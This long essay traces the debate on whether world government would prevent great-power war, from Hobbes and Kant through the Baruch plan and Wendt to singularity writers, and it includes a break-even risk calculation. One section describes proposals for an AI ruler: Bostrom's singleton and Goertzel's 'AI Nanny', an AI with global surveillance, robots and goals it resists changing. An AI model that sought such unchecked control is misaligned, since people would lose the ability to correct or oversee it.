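# Would a unified world polity make great-power war less likely or more likely? The debate from Kant to the age of superintelligence

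## What the question asks

Proposals to end war by putting all states under one authority go back to ancient times. In recent decades, some writers on artificial intelligence have offered a new reason for them. These writers expect a singularity, a period of runaway technological change driven by AI that improves AI, and they hold that humanity must unite politically before it arrives, or because it is approaching. On this view, separate states would race to build the most capable machines, and the race could end in a war between the strongest states. A united world, they argue, would have no such race and no more wars of that kind.

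Their opponents expect states that are able to fight to resist a bid for unity, which might then start the war it aims to prevent. Even if the bid succeeded, the united world could have civil wars. It could also become a tyranny, with no rival state left to oppose it or take in refugees.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the words mean. A great power is a state strong enough to fight any other state in the system with a serious chance of success, even if it is not the equal of the strongest. A critic in Foreign Affairs' *Brooks and Wohlforth and Their Critics*, an exchange about American power, points out that great powers have never been exact peers, and that Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as great powers because they could "make a good showing" in a war against other leading countries. Great powers exist in anarchy, which in international relations means only that no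 authority stands above states. States in anarchy can still trade, sign treaties and keep the peace for decades.

A world polity is any arrangement that can make and enforce binding decisions over all the former great powers. A world state is a world polity whose government holds a monopoly on legitimate force. This definition extends the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state from a particular territory to the whole world.

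### Forms a world polity could take

In a federation, member states give a common authority control over war and keep many other powers for themselves. Writers differ on how much the members would have to give up. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) requires that members no longer see one another as physical threats, that they all defend any member that is attacked, and that they have a procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. National armies could remain, and the common authority could contract enforcement out to them, roughly along the lines of NATO. No single leader would need to have final authority. A fully integrated European Union that expanded to cover the globe would qualify.

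The legal scholar Richard Falk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), set a stricter minimum. It includes compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, some centralised leadership, and complete disarmament of states and regions. Disarmament matters most for the question of war because it would remove the armies with which members used to threaten one another. A federation of Wendt's sort could still contain those armies.

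An empire unifies the world when one state conquers or absorbs the others and rules them from its own centre. Wendt, following Weber, does not count a group that rules by coercion alone as a state, so whether such an empire is a world state depends on its legitimacy. He allows that conquered peoples might come to accept their conqueror, but if it never recognises them as full members, he expects them to try to break away eventually and anarchy to return.

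In an AI-run order, a machine would make the highest decisions. The usual candidate is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. It might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, if AI systems kept improving AI systems in a process known as an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that such a ruler could be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. It need not resemble a large bureaucracy.

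In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave arrangements of this kind their most general name, a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. It could even be a moral code, if its followers favour one another so reliably that everyone else has an incentive to join. Bostrom thinks a good singleton would be desirable partly because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve, but he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

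The most modest form of world polity is a treaty body with enforcement powers. States keep their governments and armies but submit to a common authority in one field, such as nuclear material or the training of very large AI models. Existing bodies mostly fall short of this. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries get civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any country it finds building a bomb in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has no force of its own to make the country stop.

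It seems that global bodies could enforce their decisions directly without becoming a world government, though Assadi concludes otherwise. For example, a treaty body might be able to close a great power's AI laboratories against that power's will. It would be a world polity within its field, but if its members still held nearly all the world's weapons, it would have no monopoly on force and so would not be a world state. It would also not be a singleton, since Bostrom's definition requires control over such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. The lines between these categories are blurred in any case. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, and a worldwide confederation on that pattern would raise the same doubt.

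All of these forms differ from unipolarity, a system of many states in which one is far stronger than the rest but does not govern them. In *Unrest Assured*, a study of American power after the Cold War, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro argues that a unipolar system is still anarchic, because the strongest state cannot control events everywhere and the others keep real freedom to pursue their own policies. If that state became able to control how all others behave abroad, the system would become a hierarchy. So the American record since 1989 can show how a dominant state affects the frequency of war, but it is at best indirect evidence about a world polity.

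### When a war changes its name

If one polity rules everyone, there are no separate great powers and therefore no great-power wars. This is true by definition, and it doesn't show whether fewer people would die.

Suppose that the United States, China and Russia joined a federation of the looser kind and kept their forces as regional commands. Some years later, two of the commands fight over a disputed election to the federal presidency. They use the same divisions and missiles as before the union, perhaps across the same borders, but historians would call it a civil war. The Correlates of War project, whose list of interstate wars Monteiro uses, puts wars between states and wars within states in different categories, so its count of interstate wars would exclude this one.

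Enforcement raises the same difficulty. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer who in 1713 proposed a permanent league of Europe's princes, wanted all members to take up arms together against any member that defied the league's decisions. Although such action might pass for policing if the target were a small state, against a great power it would be a great-power war, even if it were legally classed as something else.

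Unipolarity shows that this worry is more than hypothetical. Monteiro accepts that great-power war is impossible in a unipolar world, because it has only one great power. Yet by his count the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. None of those wars came near the scale of a world war, so the absence of great-power war may still have been a great benefit. But Monteiro can call such a war impossible partly because he uses a strict standard, under which nuclear-armed Russia and China were only "major powers", able to deter the United States but unable to match its reach. Under the looser standard of making a good showing in war, an American war with either of them might well have counted as a great-power war.

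A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including threats from within. A world government that could lose a civil war is therefore not a singleton, and the claim that a singleton would be safe from such a war is true by definition. It is an open question whether people could build a government that meets this definition, and for how long it would continue to meet it.

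The useful comparison is between the chance of war among separate great powers and the chance of internal war of comparable size. Internal war here means large-scale organised fighting inside a single polity, including civil war and wars of secession. The comparison excludes smaller conflicts, such as a border skirmish between two states or a local rising that a few battalions could put down.

### Transition risk, internal war and tyranny

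Transition risk, unlike the risk of internal war, arises before a world polity exists. It is the chance that creating one, or resisting its creation, causes a major war. Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised the problem in 1756 in his comments on Saint-Pierre's league. He thought the plan perfectly rational but achievable only through revolution, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that the revolution might do more harm than the league would ever prevent.

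This risk depends on how the world unifies. Assadi separates voluntary union, in which national elites cede power to common institutions, from world conquest, and expects that any real case would mix the two. Conquest seems more dangerous, though perhaps not always. If a singularity gave one country an overwhelming lead, its rivals might submit without fighting, or they might attack before the lead became overwhelming. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and dangerous.

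Tyranny is a separate danger because it need not involve war. When a state becomes a tyranny today, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, shelter its refugees or show its subjects that people live better elsewhere. A world polity would have no neighbours to do any of this. The worst case is stable totalitarianism, total rule that lasts indefinitely because nothing inside or outside can end it.

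Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A federation that let every member keep its army might be easy to join and hard to turn into a tyranny, but then break apart in a terrible internal war. An empire that disarmed everyone might be less likely to end in such a war, but states would be harder to bring in and a tyrant could take control more easily.

### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how the two risks of war trade off. Let h be the yearly chance of a great-power war among separate states, c the yearly chance of a comparable internal war after union, t the transition risk, and T the number of years considered.

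If the states stay separate, each year passes without such a war with probability 1 − h, so the chance of T peaceful years in a row is (1 − h)^T. If they unite, they must first get through the transition, with probability 1 − t, and then through T years with a yearly risk of c. Union lowers the total chance of war if

(1 − t)(1 − c)^T > (1 − h)^T

which is the same as

t < 1 − [(1 − h)/(1 − c)]^T.

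Take h = 0.5% and c = 0.2%, so that union cuts the yearly risk by more than half.

| Years (T) | Chance of at least one war, separate states | Chance of at least one war, after a peaceful union | Highest transition risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 18.1% | 26% |

Union is worth a transition risk of up to about 26% over a century but only about 3% over a decade, because the states run that risk once, at the start, while the benefit builds up year by year. For short periods the limit is roughly (h − c) × T, which here means 0.3 percentage points for every year the union lasts. A union that fell apart after ten years would have justified only the ten-year risk, even if its founders had hoped it would last longer.

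These numbers are illustrative. There is some historical evidence about h, but nobody has observed c, because no state has ever ruled the whole world. The result also depends heavily on the guess for c. If c were 0.4%, the hundred-year limit would drop from 26% to just under 10%, and if c were as high as h, no transition risk would be worth taking.

The singularity writers' case for haste depends on h rising steeply in the decade when superintelligence arrives. Someone who mainly wants unity for that decade has a short T, and on the figures above should accept very little risk to get it. But if a race for superintelligence pushed h to 5% a year while c stayed at 0.2%, it would be worth accepting a transition risk of up to about 39% for ten years of union. A race that tense could easily raise t as well, though, since a state that already fears attack has more reason to see a plan for world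 unity as a cover for conquest.

The sum treats all wars as equally severe, so a short internal war counts as much as a nuclear exchange during the transition. This simplification matters more than the choice of numbers. Anyone who expects the war over unification to be worse than the wars unification would prevent should accept a lower t than the table gives.

The sum also leaves out tyranny, and so favours the worst governments. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Such a regime would have a c close to zero. On these figures it would justify a transition risk of up to 39% over a century, compared with 26% for a freer federation that ran some risk of civil war.

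## World government and war before AI: from Kant to Wendt

Philosophers and politicians argued about transition risk, internal war and tyranny for centuries before anyone connected these problems with AI. Much of the argument goes back to Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war had brought down the monarchy.

### Hobbes and the common power

Hobbes asked how people would live if nobody had the power to make the rest keep the peace. He thought people were equal at least in that even a weak person can kill a strong one, by stealth or with the help of friends, so nobody is safe. Everyone has to guard against everyone else, the best defence is often to strike first, and people who would rather live quietly end up fighting. Hobbes called life in this condition "nasty, brutish, and short". His solution was for everyone to submit to a common power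 strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. He thought this worth doing even if that power turned out to be harsh, because civil war was worse.

This is an argument about internal war, and it accepts some risk of tyranny in order to prevent it. Hobbes did not conclude that kings also need a ruler above them, although he saw that they lack one and compared them to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at one another. He thought that subjects can work and trade under their kings' protection even while the kings threaten each other, so anarchy among states does not bring the misery that it brings to individuals. In his account of the argument, Wendt points out that states are also harder to destroy than people, and so can tolerate more danger.

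Wendt adds, following the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that Hobbes was defending existing states by warning people what would happen if they stopped obeying. It is much harder to use his argument to create a common power where there is none. Everyone may be better off under one, but the first to lay down their arms have nobody to protect them, so each waits for the others. Another problem remains even after the common power exists, because somebody has to protect its armed soldiers and police from each other. Hobbes would say that the sovereign does this, but the sovereign's power consists of those same soldiers and police. The problem would be acute in a world state whose members kept their national armies.

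### Kant's league

Immanuel Kant did at first extend the argument to states. In a 1784 essay he wrote that states are in the same position as individuals without a government and should leave it the same way, by forming a federation with common laws and the power to enforce them. Even the smallest state could then rely on the federation for its security. Over the next decade he moved away from this view, as Kleingeld shows in *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006).

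Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), held that reason points to a world republic that would eventually include all the peoples of the earth. But he observed that states do not want one, so he proposed a voluntary league instead. Its members would keep their sovereignty and agree not to fight one another, with no higher authority to enforce the agreement. He called the league a "negative surrogate" for the world republic and admitted that war could still break out at any time.

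Kant gives his best-known reason for caution in the *First Supplement* to the essay. If one power absorbed all the others, he wrote, the result would be a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so the monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy (by which he seems to have meant disorder as well as the lack of a common authority).

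In Kant's warning, tyranny comes first and internal war probably follows. Later writers often remember only the tyranny. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, credits Kant with the fear that a world tyranny could be invulnerable. That is a serious worry, but in the supplement Kant describes nearly the opposite, a despotism too weak to hold its territory together. If Kant was right, a world tyranny would be terrible but would not last. His reasoning about size made good sense when an order from the capital took months to reach the edge of an empire. Better communications have since weakened it by making collapse less likely, which also makes the tyranny more frightening.

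The passage is about a monarchy that forms when one state swallows the rest, so it doesn't obviously count against a republic that states join freely. Scholars still disagree about what Kant ultimately wanted. Most read him as settling for the league. Some think consistency required him to call for a federation with coercive powers, because if individuals ought to accept enforceable laws, so should states. Kleingeld thinks he saw the league as the only acceptable way to reach a world republic. On her reading, people without any laws gain something by entering even an imperfect state. But the citizens of a republic already have laws they gave themselves, and if other states force them into a federation, those states override the citizens' own decisions. Kant wrote in his notes for the essay that a state may resist being forced to join.

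Read in this way, Kant's main objection is to forced unification, and so to the transition. He argues on grounds of right and does not try to estimate how many people would die. But he also noticed that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure a lasting peace by ruling the whole world if it could. This bears on the practical danger, because where several strong states have this wish, none can act on it without alarming the others.

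Kant hoped that peace could spread without a common enforcer. He expected republics to be slow to start wars, because the citizens who had to consent to a war would also have to fight in it and pay for it. A powerful republic could become the centre of the league, and others would join one by one. Trade would give states another reason to avoid war. The record since then is mixed. Kleingeld notes that in the 1980s scholars drew attention to the absence of wars between democracies over the previous two centuries. This supports Kant's view of republics but shows little about whether the league would work. Kant had France in mind as the league's centre, and within a few years France was conquering its neighbours under Napoleon. He is said to have hoped that Napoleon would bring perpetual peace.

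### The bomb and the one-world movement

World government remained mostly a subject for philosophers and novelists until the Second World War. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made it a political cause for a few years. Albert Einstein, University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson immediately called for a world state. According to Craig, they acted less out of idealism than out of a belief that nothing else could prevent a third world war with atomic weapons.

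Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, gave the movement a simple theory in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which Reader's Digest serialised. He argued that war breaks out wherever sovereign groups of equal standing come into contact, whether they are tribes, cities or nations, and that it stops when a higher law covers them all. Hobbes had argued that individuals need a common sovereign to keep the peace, and Reves extended the argument to states, which Hobbes had exempted. The theory implies that a world government would end great-power war, but it does not easily explain civil war, which breaks out among people already under one law.

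In the Atlantic in November 1945, Einstein said that he feared a tyrannical world government but feared another war more. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found the new government together, and the Americans to entrust it with the secret of the bomb.

The American government looked for something narrower than world government. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and in March the State Department released a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee behind it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who wrote it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

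The consultants proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. States would be free to do only the safer kinds of work. The consultants rejected the more obvious scheme, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would always be trying to guess a government's intentions. Under the proposal, the authority would spread its plants over many countries. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize the plants on its own soil, and other states would see this and have time to respond, perhaps a year. The consultants relied on this warning and proposed no system of punishments.

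The proposed international authority would have been a world polity in one field, with control over the most dangerous nuclear material but no army. President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch thought it needed stronger enforcement. He kept the authority and its right to send inspectors into every country, but in June 1946 he added demands that violators face swift and certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator, including itself. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only once the control system was working.

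Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing a treaty that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would discuss means of control separately. Each government would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, trusting the Americans to disarm at the end. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any good way to learn whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

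The dispute over the veto was just as hard to settle. In 1946 most members of the United Nations usually sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet government would have had to let its rivals judge whether it had cheated. And if a great power had cheated and refused to stop, punishing it seriously would have meant war, as under Saint-Pierre's league.

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Craig believes the plan's drafters quietly intended it to fail, so that both countries could carry on with their atomic projects. Baruch's additions fit that reading, since the Soviet government was very unlikely to give up its veto. But Stalin already had a bomb project under way and ran a country largely closed to foreigners.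 He seems unlikely to have accepted any inspection scheme, so softer terms might well have failed too.

The failure caused no war, but it weakened the case for world government, because the two strongest states were not going to share a government if they would not share control of uranium. A Senate subcommittee was still considering motions in favour of world federalism in 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb, and Craig writes that serious talk of world government soon largely disappeared.

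### Russell's ultimatum

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, saw this monopoly as a chance that would not come again. He proposed that the United States and its allies form a confederation and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join.

In Craig's harsher summary, Russell thought global government was immediately necessary and saw war on the Soviet Union as the only way to get it. For much of this period, Russell seems to have expected Stalin to give in to the threat of war. But the two versions differ less than they appear to, because such a threat works only if the side making it is ready to carry it out.

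Russell was an early example of someone deliberately accepting a very high transition risk. He compared a war in the late 1940s, in which one side had a few atomic bombs, with a later war in which both sides had many. If the later war was nearly certain, the earlier one, or the threat of it, was the lesser evil. The argument is valid, but it depends on two guesses.

One guess is that the American nuclear monopoly would have made the war short. Later estimates put the American stockpile at only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army was already in central Europe. Even after a victory, the winners would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or persuade it to join the confederation in good faith. The other guess is about how likely a later war was. In the 77 years since the Soviet test, the United States and Russia have not fought a nuclear war. This is evidence against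 the view that such a war was almost certain within a few years, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without a war would be about 46%.

Two decades later, in *Peace, Empire, and World Government*, the historian Arnold Toynbee (1967) looked at the longer record of attempts to unite the world by force. He counted five bids for supremacy in modern Europe: one by the Habsburg emperor Charles V, two by France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and two by Germany in the world wars. Other states foiled all five, in wars that tended to get larger.

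That is strong evidence that would-be conquerors meet resistance, but it comes from one system of states over about 450 years. Toynbee himself describes the Roman and Chinese empires, which united much of their known worlds and, he thinks, gave millions of people peace for centuries at a time.

He even wondered whether the world would have been better off if Napoleon had won. In his view, a French empire would eventually have won over its subjects and spread to the rest of the world before anyone invented the bomb. He pointed out that western Germany and northern Italy benefited from French administration long after French rule ended. But as Kleingeld notes, when the French republic set out in the 1790s to free other peoples from their tyrants, most of them did not see the invasion as a liberation.

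Toynbee concluded that a world government could now come only by consent, not conquest, because a war with atomic weapons would probably destroy both sides. By his argument, Russell's scheme was feasible only during the brief period when one great power could attack another without fear of atomic retaliation.

### Niebuhr and Waltz

The best-known American critic of the one-world movement was Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian and a leading realist. Realists in international relations hold that states in anarchy have to put power and security first. In his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government", Niebuhr argued that a community has to exist before a government can rule it, whereas the movement expected the government to come first. He thought people obey a government mainly because they already feel that they belong together, and that laws and police can strengthen a community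 but cannot create one. World federalists often cited the American constitution as a model, but Niebuhr replied that the American states had already formed a common bond in their war of independence.

He also doubted that the bomb could supply the missing bond. Fear of a common enemy has often brought peoples together, but in 1949 the Americans and Russians feared each other.

Niebuhr's objection mainly concerns internal war. A world government without a community behind it would have to rely on force, and with too little force it would face rebellion or break up. His objection also concerns tyranny, because a government strong enough to hold such a world together against its people's will would have to be very harsh.

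The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile changed Niebuhr's view of a world state as a goal. Craig reports that around 1960 Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, another leading realist, decided that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. But they could not say how to create one, since neither superpower would agree to it. *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* (Diskaya, 2012) gives a more hopeful account, in which both men believed that fear of all-out nuclear war could help people build a world state. That would still depend on fear having an effect that Niebuhr had ruled out in 1949.

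Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the next generation, thought it would be dangerous to try to create a strong world government. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states will hand power to a central agency only if it can protect them. The stronger its members are, and the more they threaten one another, the more power the agency needs. But a more powerful agency gives its members more reason to fight for control of it. The prospect of world government would therefore lead states to prepare for a world civil war.

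Waltz's objection covers both the transition and internal war, since states would arm themselves before the union and might fight over it afterwards. In one way it is harder to answer than Niebuhr's, because it does not depend on the members having little in common. States that share a language and a religion could still fight over who commands the common army.

One possible answer is to limit the power of each office in a world government, so that none is worth a war. Craig describes the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who favours a world republic that divides and restrains power, as the American founders tried to do. It is unclear how far this can go, because a government too weak to be worth capturing may also be too weak to stop a great power from attacking its neighbour.

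Waltz also came to think that the world could manage without a common government. In 1959 he had written that wars happen because nothing prevents them. By 1981, as Diskaya recounts, he was arguing that nuclear weapons did prevent them, at least between states that could each strike back after an attack. He thought the world would be safer if more states had nuclear weapons. In terms of the break-even sum, he believed the yearly risk of great-power war was very low without any union.

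Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that military organisations make mistakes, and that some new nuclear states would run their forces in ways that made deliberate or accidental war more likely. Diskaya also points to the crises over the Taiwan Strait in 1958, Berlin in 1958–59 and Cuba in 1962, which came close to nuclear war.

Craig argues against relying on deterrence because it has to work for as long as separate states keep nuclear weapons, which may be a very long time. Even if the risk of war were only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one war in a thousand years would be about 63%. This is a fair point, but the same arithmetic applies to internal war in a world state, which people who make the argument don't always notice.

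### Wendt's five stages

Most earlier writers had asked whether people should build a world state. In 2003 Alexander Wendt argued that one would emerge whether or not people set out to build it, probably within 100 to 200 years, though he added that his theory does not depend on this estimate.

Wendt sees two forces at work. One is the growing destructiveness of weapons. In anarchy, states arm because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. A better weapon may win a war, so some states invent new ones and the others have to copy them or risk defeat. Over time, every war between equals becomes more destructive. Wendt takes from Deudney the idea that more destructive weapons also change how large a state must be to protect its people. States used to be like billiard balls, with hard shells that could take a blow, but nuclear weapons have made them more like eggs. Hobbes treated states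 differently from people because states were hard to kill, and that reason no longer holds.

Wendt doesn't think this is enough by itself. As Kavka had pointed out, a person in Hobbes's state of nature can kill a rival and live, but a state that attacks a nuclear power cannot expect to survive. States may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. They also still face Hobbes's problem of who disarms first.

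So Wendt adds a second force, the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People want others to treat them as subjects whose lives and rights count, both as individuals and as members of a group, and they will sometimes die for this. A master can force a slave to show respect, but respect from someone the master holds in contempt is worth little. Orders based on unequal recognition are therefore hard to maintain and unstable in the long run. But when two groups recognise each other as equals, they begin to see themselves as part of a larger "we". This is in effect a reply to Niebuhr, because it offers an account of how a world community might form.

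The two forces push states through five stages. The order is more logical than historical, and Wendt allows for skipped stages and reversals.

| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt expects it to change |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; they treat each other as enemies | Strong states conquer weak ones, and equals wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited war is still legitimate | Wars become more costly, and citizens become less willing to die in them |
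| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | States have no duty to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | Members can still leave, rearm and decide for themselves whom to kill |
| World state | A common authority over the use of force | Wendt sees nothing inside it that must lead to its collapse |

To explain why states would take on a duty to defend others, Wendt imagines three states. A and B are at peace, and each saves money because it no longer has to guard their common border. Then C threatens B alone. If C conquers B, A will have an enemy on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to help B even though nobody has attacked A. He expects states that form such lasting alliances to survive better than those that don't.

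The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest, especially for great powers, which lose the most by it. Wendt argues that they will not be able to stay out for ever. He predicts that destructive weapons will spread to small states and to groups such as al-Qaeda, and that weaker states will band together to form new great powers. In the end, the great powers will find it safer to accept common rules than to hold out against everyone else. He may be right, but a great power threatened by many small enemies might instead try to disarm them by force, or build better defences and keep its sovereignty.

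Wendt's most striking evidence is an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, adds the growth of the European Union and the great powers' habit of seeking United Nations approval before using force. He also says that states now regard conquering other states as completely illegitimate. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine without UN approval. Britain has left the European Union. Wendt's theory allows for such setbacks, but this is part of the difficulty with it, because almost any reversal could count as temporary. The fall in the number of communities is evidence of a trend, but much of it came through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous among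 the strongest states.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, attacked Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Constructivists, of whom Wendt is the best known, hold that people's ideas and choices shape world politics. Shannon replied that if this is true, people can also choose to keep separate states, and history can go backwards as well as forwards. Wendt had anticipated something like this objection, and says that human choices affect the path and the speed but not the end-state. He doesn't fully explain why people who can choose the path could never choose to stop. Deudney, who shares much of Wendt's view about weapons, claims only that a world state is becoming more useful and more probable.

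Wendt thinks that a despotic world state would eventually break up, like any other empire that denies its subjects recognition. He expects a stable world state to treat its members as equals from the start. He also questions whether anarchy is much better, since a state can now kill thousands of foreigners without answering to any of them. By 2015 he had made this point central to his case. Liberal democrats believe that those who hold power should answer to the people they affect, and he argues that sovereign states break this rule whenever they go to war. This is a good argument against unaccountable wars, but it does not show that a world government would be any more accountable.

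Wendt's argument about internal war has a weakness that follows partly from his own distinction between the wish to be treated as an equal under the law and the wish to be respected as special. He says that demands for special respect never end, and great-power status is one of his examples. A world state can give everyone equal rights, but it cannot easily satisfy a former great power that wants to be more than an equal. Wendt expects the law to keep such struggles peaceful and counts any remaining violence as crime, but that violence could be a civil war if the former great power still has its army.

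Wendt's theory is least reassuring about the transition to a world state. He argues that the growing destructiveness of war pushes states towards union, and suggests that the memory of some future catastrophe, perhaps a regional nuclear war, might help to hold them together. A larger nuclear war could end the process. Wendt allows that an outside shock such as an asteroid or a plague could stop a world state from forming, but nuclear war would not be an outside shock, because nuclear weapons come from the same arms race that drives states towards union in his theory. He also warns that people who believe a world state is inevitable might use that belief to justify war against those who refuse to join it.

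## Singularity writers and the claim that humanity must unite, 1989 to 2023

Wendt expected a world state to take a century or two to emerge. Some writers who expected a singularity within a few decades concluded that humanity had to unite before it happened.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later in China, was one of the earliest of these writers. In 1989 he argued that within a generation or two engineers would be able to build what he called artilects, machines far more intelligent than any human. Nobody could be sure how such machines would treat people. A world state might ban them, but de Garis doubted that one would exist in time. He expected armed forces to keep building them for fear that their rivals would get smarter robot soldiers. Still, he thought the danger gave countries a very strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world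 government.

### A global democracy and a war over machines

De Garis later became much more confident about unity. De Garis (2011) predicted that a democratic world state, which he named Globa, would exist by about 2050. He believed that internet speed was doubling every year, so in 40 years it would be about a trillion times faster and people everywhere could receive the whole world's media as lifelike 3D images. Broadcasters would use English because it was the most widely understood language, which would lead more viewers to learn it. Lessons by satellite would help billions of poor people into the middle class, and they would then demand a say in politics. De Garis counted two countries a year turning democratic and concluded that every country would be a democracy within 40 years.

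He believed that democracies do not fight one another, so at that point war would end. Regional blocs like the European Union would keep merging to compete with China and India until only one was left. In this account, democracy ends war between states before Globa exists, so the world state contributes little to the peace. The forecast has also held up poorly so far. Most surveys of democracy have recorded a decline since he wrote, and Britain has left the European Union.

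De Garis was not sure the peace would last. He thought humanity would split into two main camps over whether to build artilects. Cosmists would want to build them, almost as a religious duty, while Terrans would want to prevent this for fear that the machines would wipe people out. Some people would want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their brains, and the Terrans would treat these "Cyborgs" as Cosmists.

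De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, had already described in 2008 how this dispute could become a war. Household robots get more intelligent every year, people take alarm, and political parties form around the issue. Assassinations of company heads and attacks on robot factories follow. The Terrans know they have to act before the artilects exist, because afterwards they would have no chance of winning. So they seize the global government, which de Garis thought likely to exist by mid-century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have seen this coming and armed themselves. De Garis thought the war would kill billions.

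He got that figure by extending a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million by his count), the First World War (20 million), and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are a very small sample, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His other evidence was that audiences at his talks divided about evenly on whether to build artilects. But he also noticed that most people, like himself, felt torn, and a show of hands at a lecture is weak evidence that people would kill for their side.

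Even if the details are doubtful, the scenario is a problem for anyone who hopes that unity will end great wars, because the two sides are factions, not states. Both have supporters in every country, so putting all countries under one government would neither separate nor disarm them. It might make things worse in the way Waltz feared, by giving them a single government to fight over. But de Garis also expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to build ever more intelligent weapons because neither could let the other get ahead, and a real world state would end that rivalry. It might also settle the argument over artilects by law, as states settle many bitter arguments, though de Garis thought it far from obvious that Globa would be strong enough.

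### The case for a single authority

Bostrom made a more cautious case in his 2005 note on singletons. He argued that a good singleton would have advantages, not that humanity must form one. It could prevent arms races, which he pointed out are very expensive even when no war follows. It could also help with a problem directly relevant to superintelligence, which is that a state or small group with a decisive technological lead could harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. That group might also become a singleton itself. Bostrom thought a singleton formed beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

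That is a reason to unite early. But Bostrom also warned that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group did it by force while its opponents still had significant power. Before anyone has a decisive lead, several states have that power, so a forced union is most dangerous just when a fair one would be most valuable. His argument therefore supports early union by consent, but it is of little use to anyone who cannot get that consent.

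Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and friend of de Garis, proposed that a machine should do the job. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) imagined an AI perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it goals that it was strongly disinclined to change. It would block any technology that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. Within 200 years it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Meanwhile, people would have time to work out what sort of singularity they wanted.

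Goertzel based this idea on five premises. Nobody can halt the advance of technology. As it advances, small groups can do more damage, and people become less able to see the danger coming. A nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity. A permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable.

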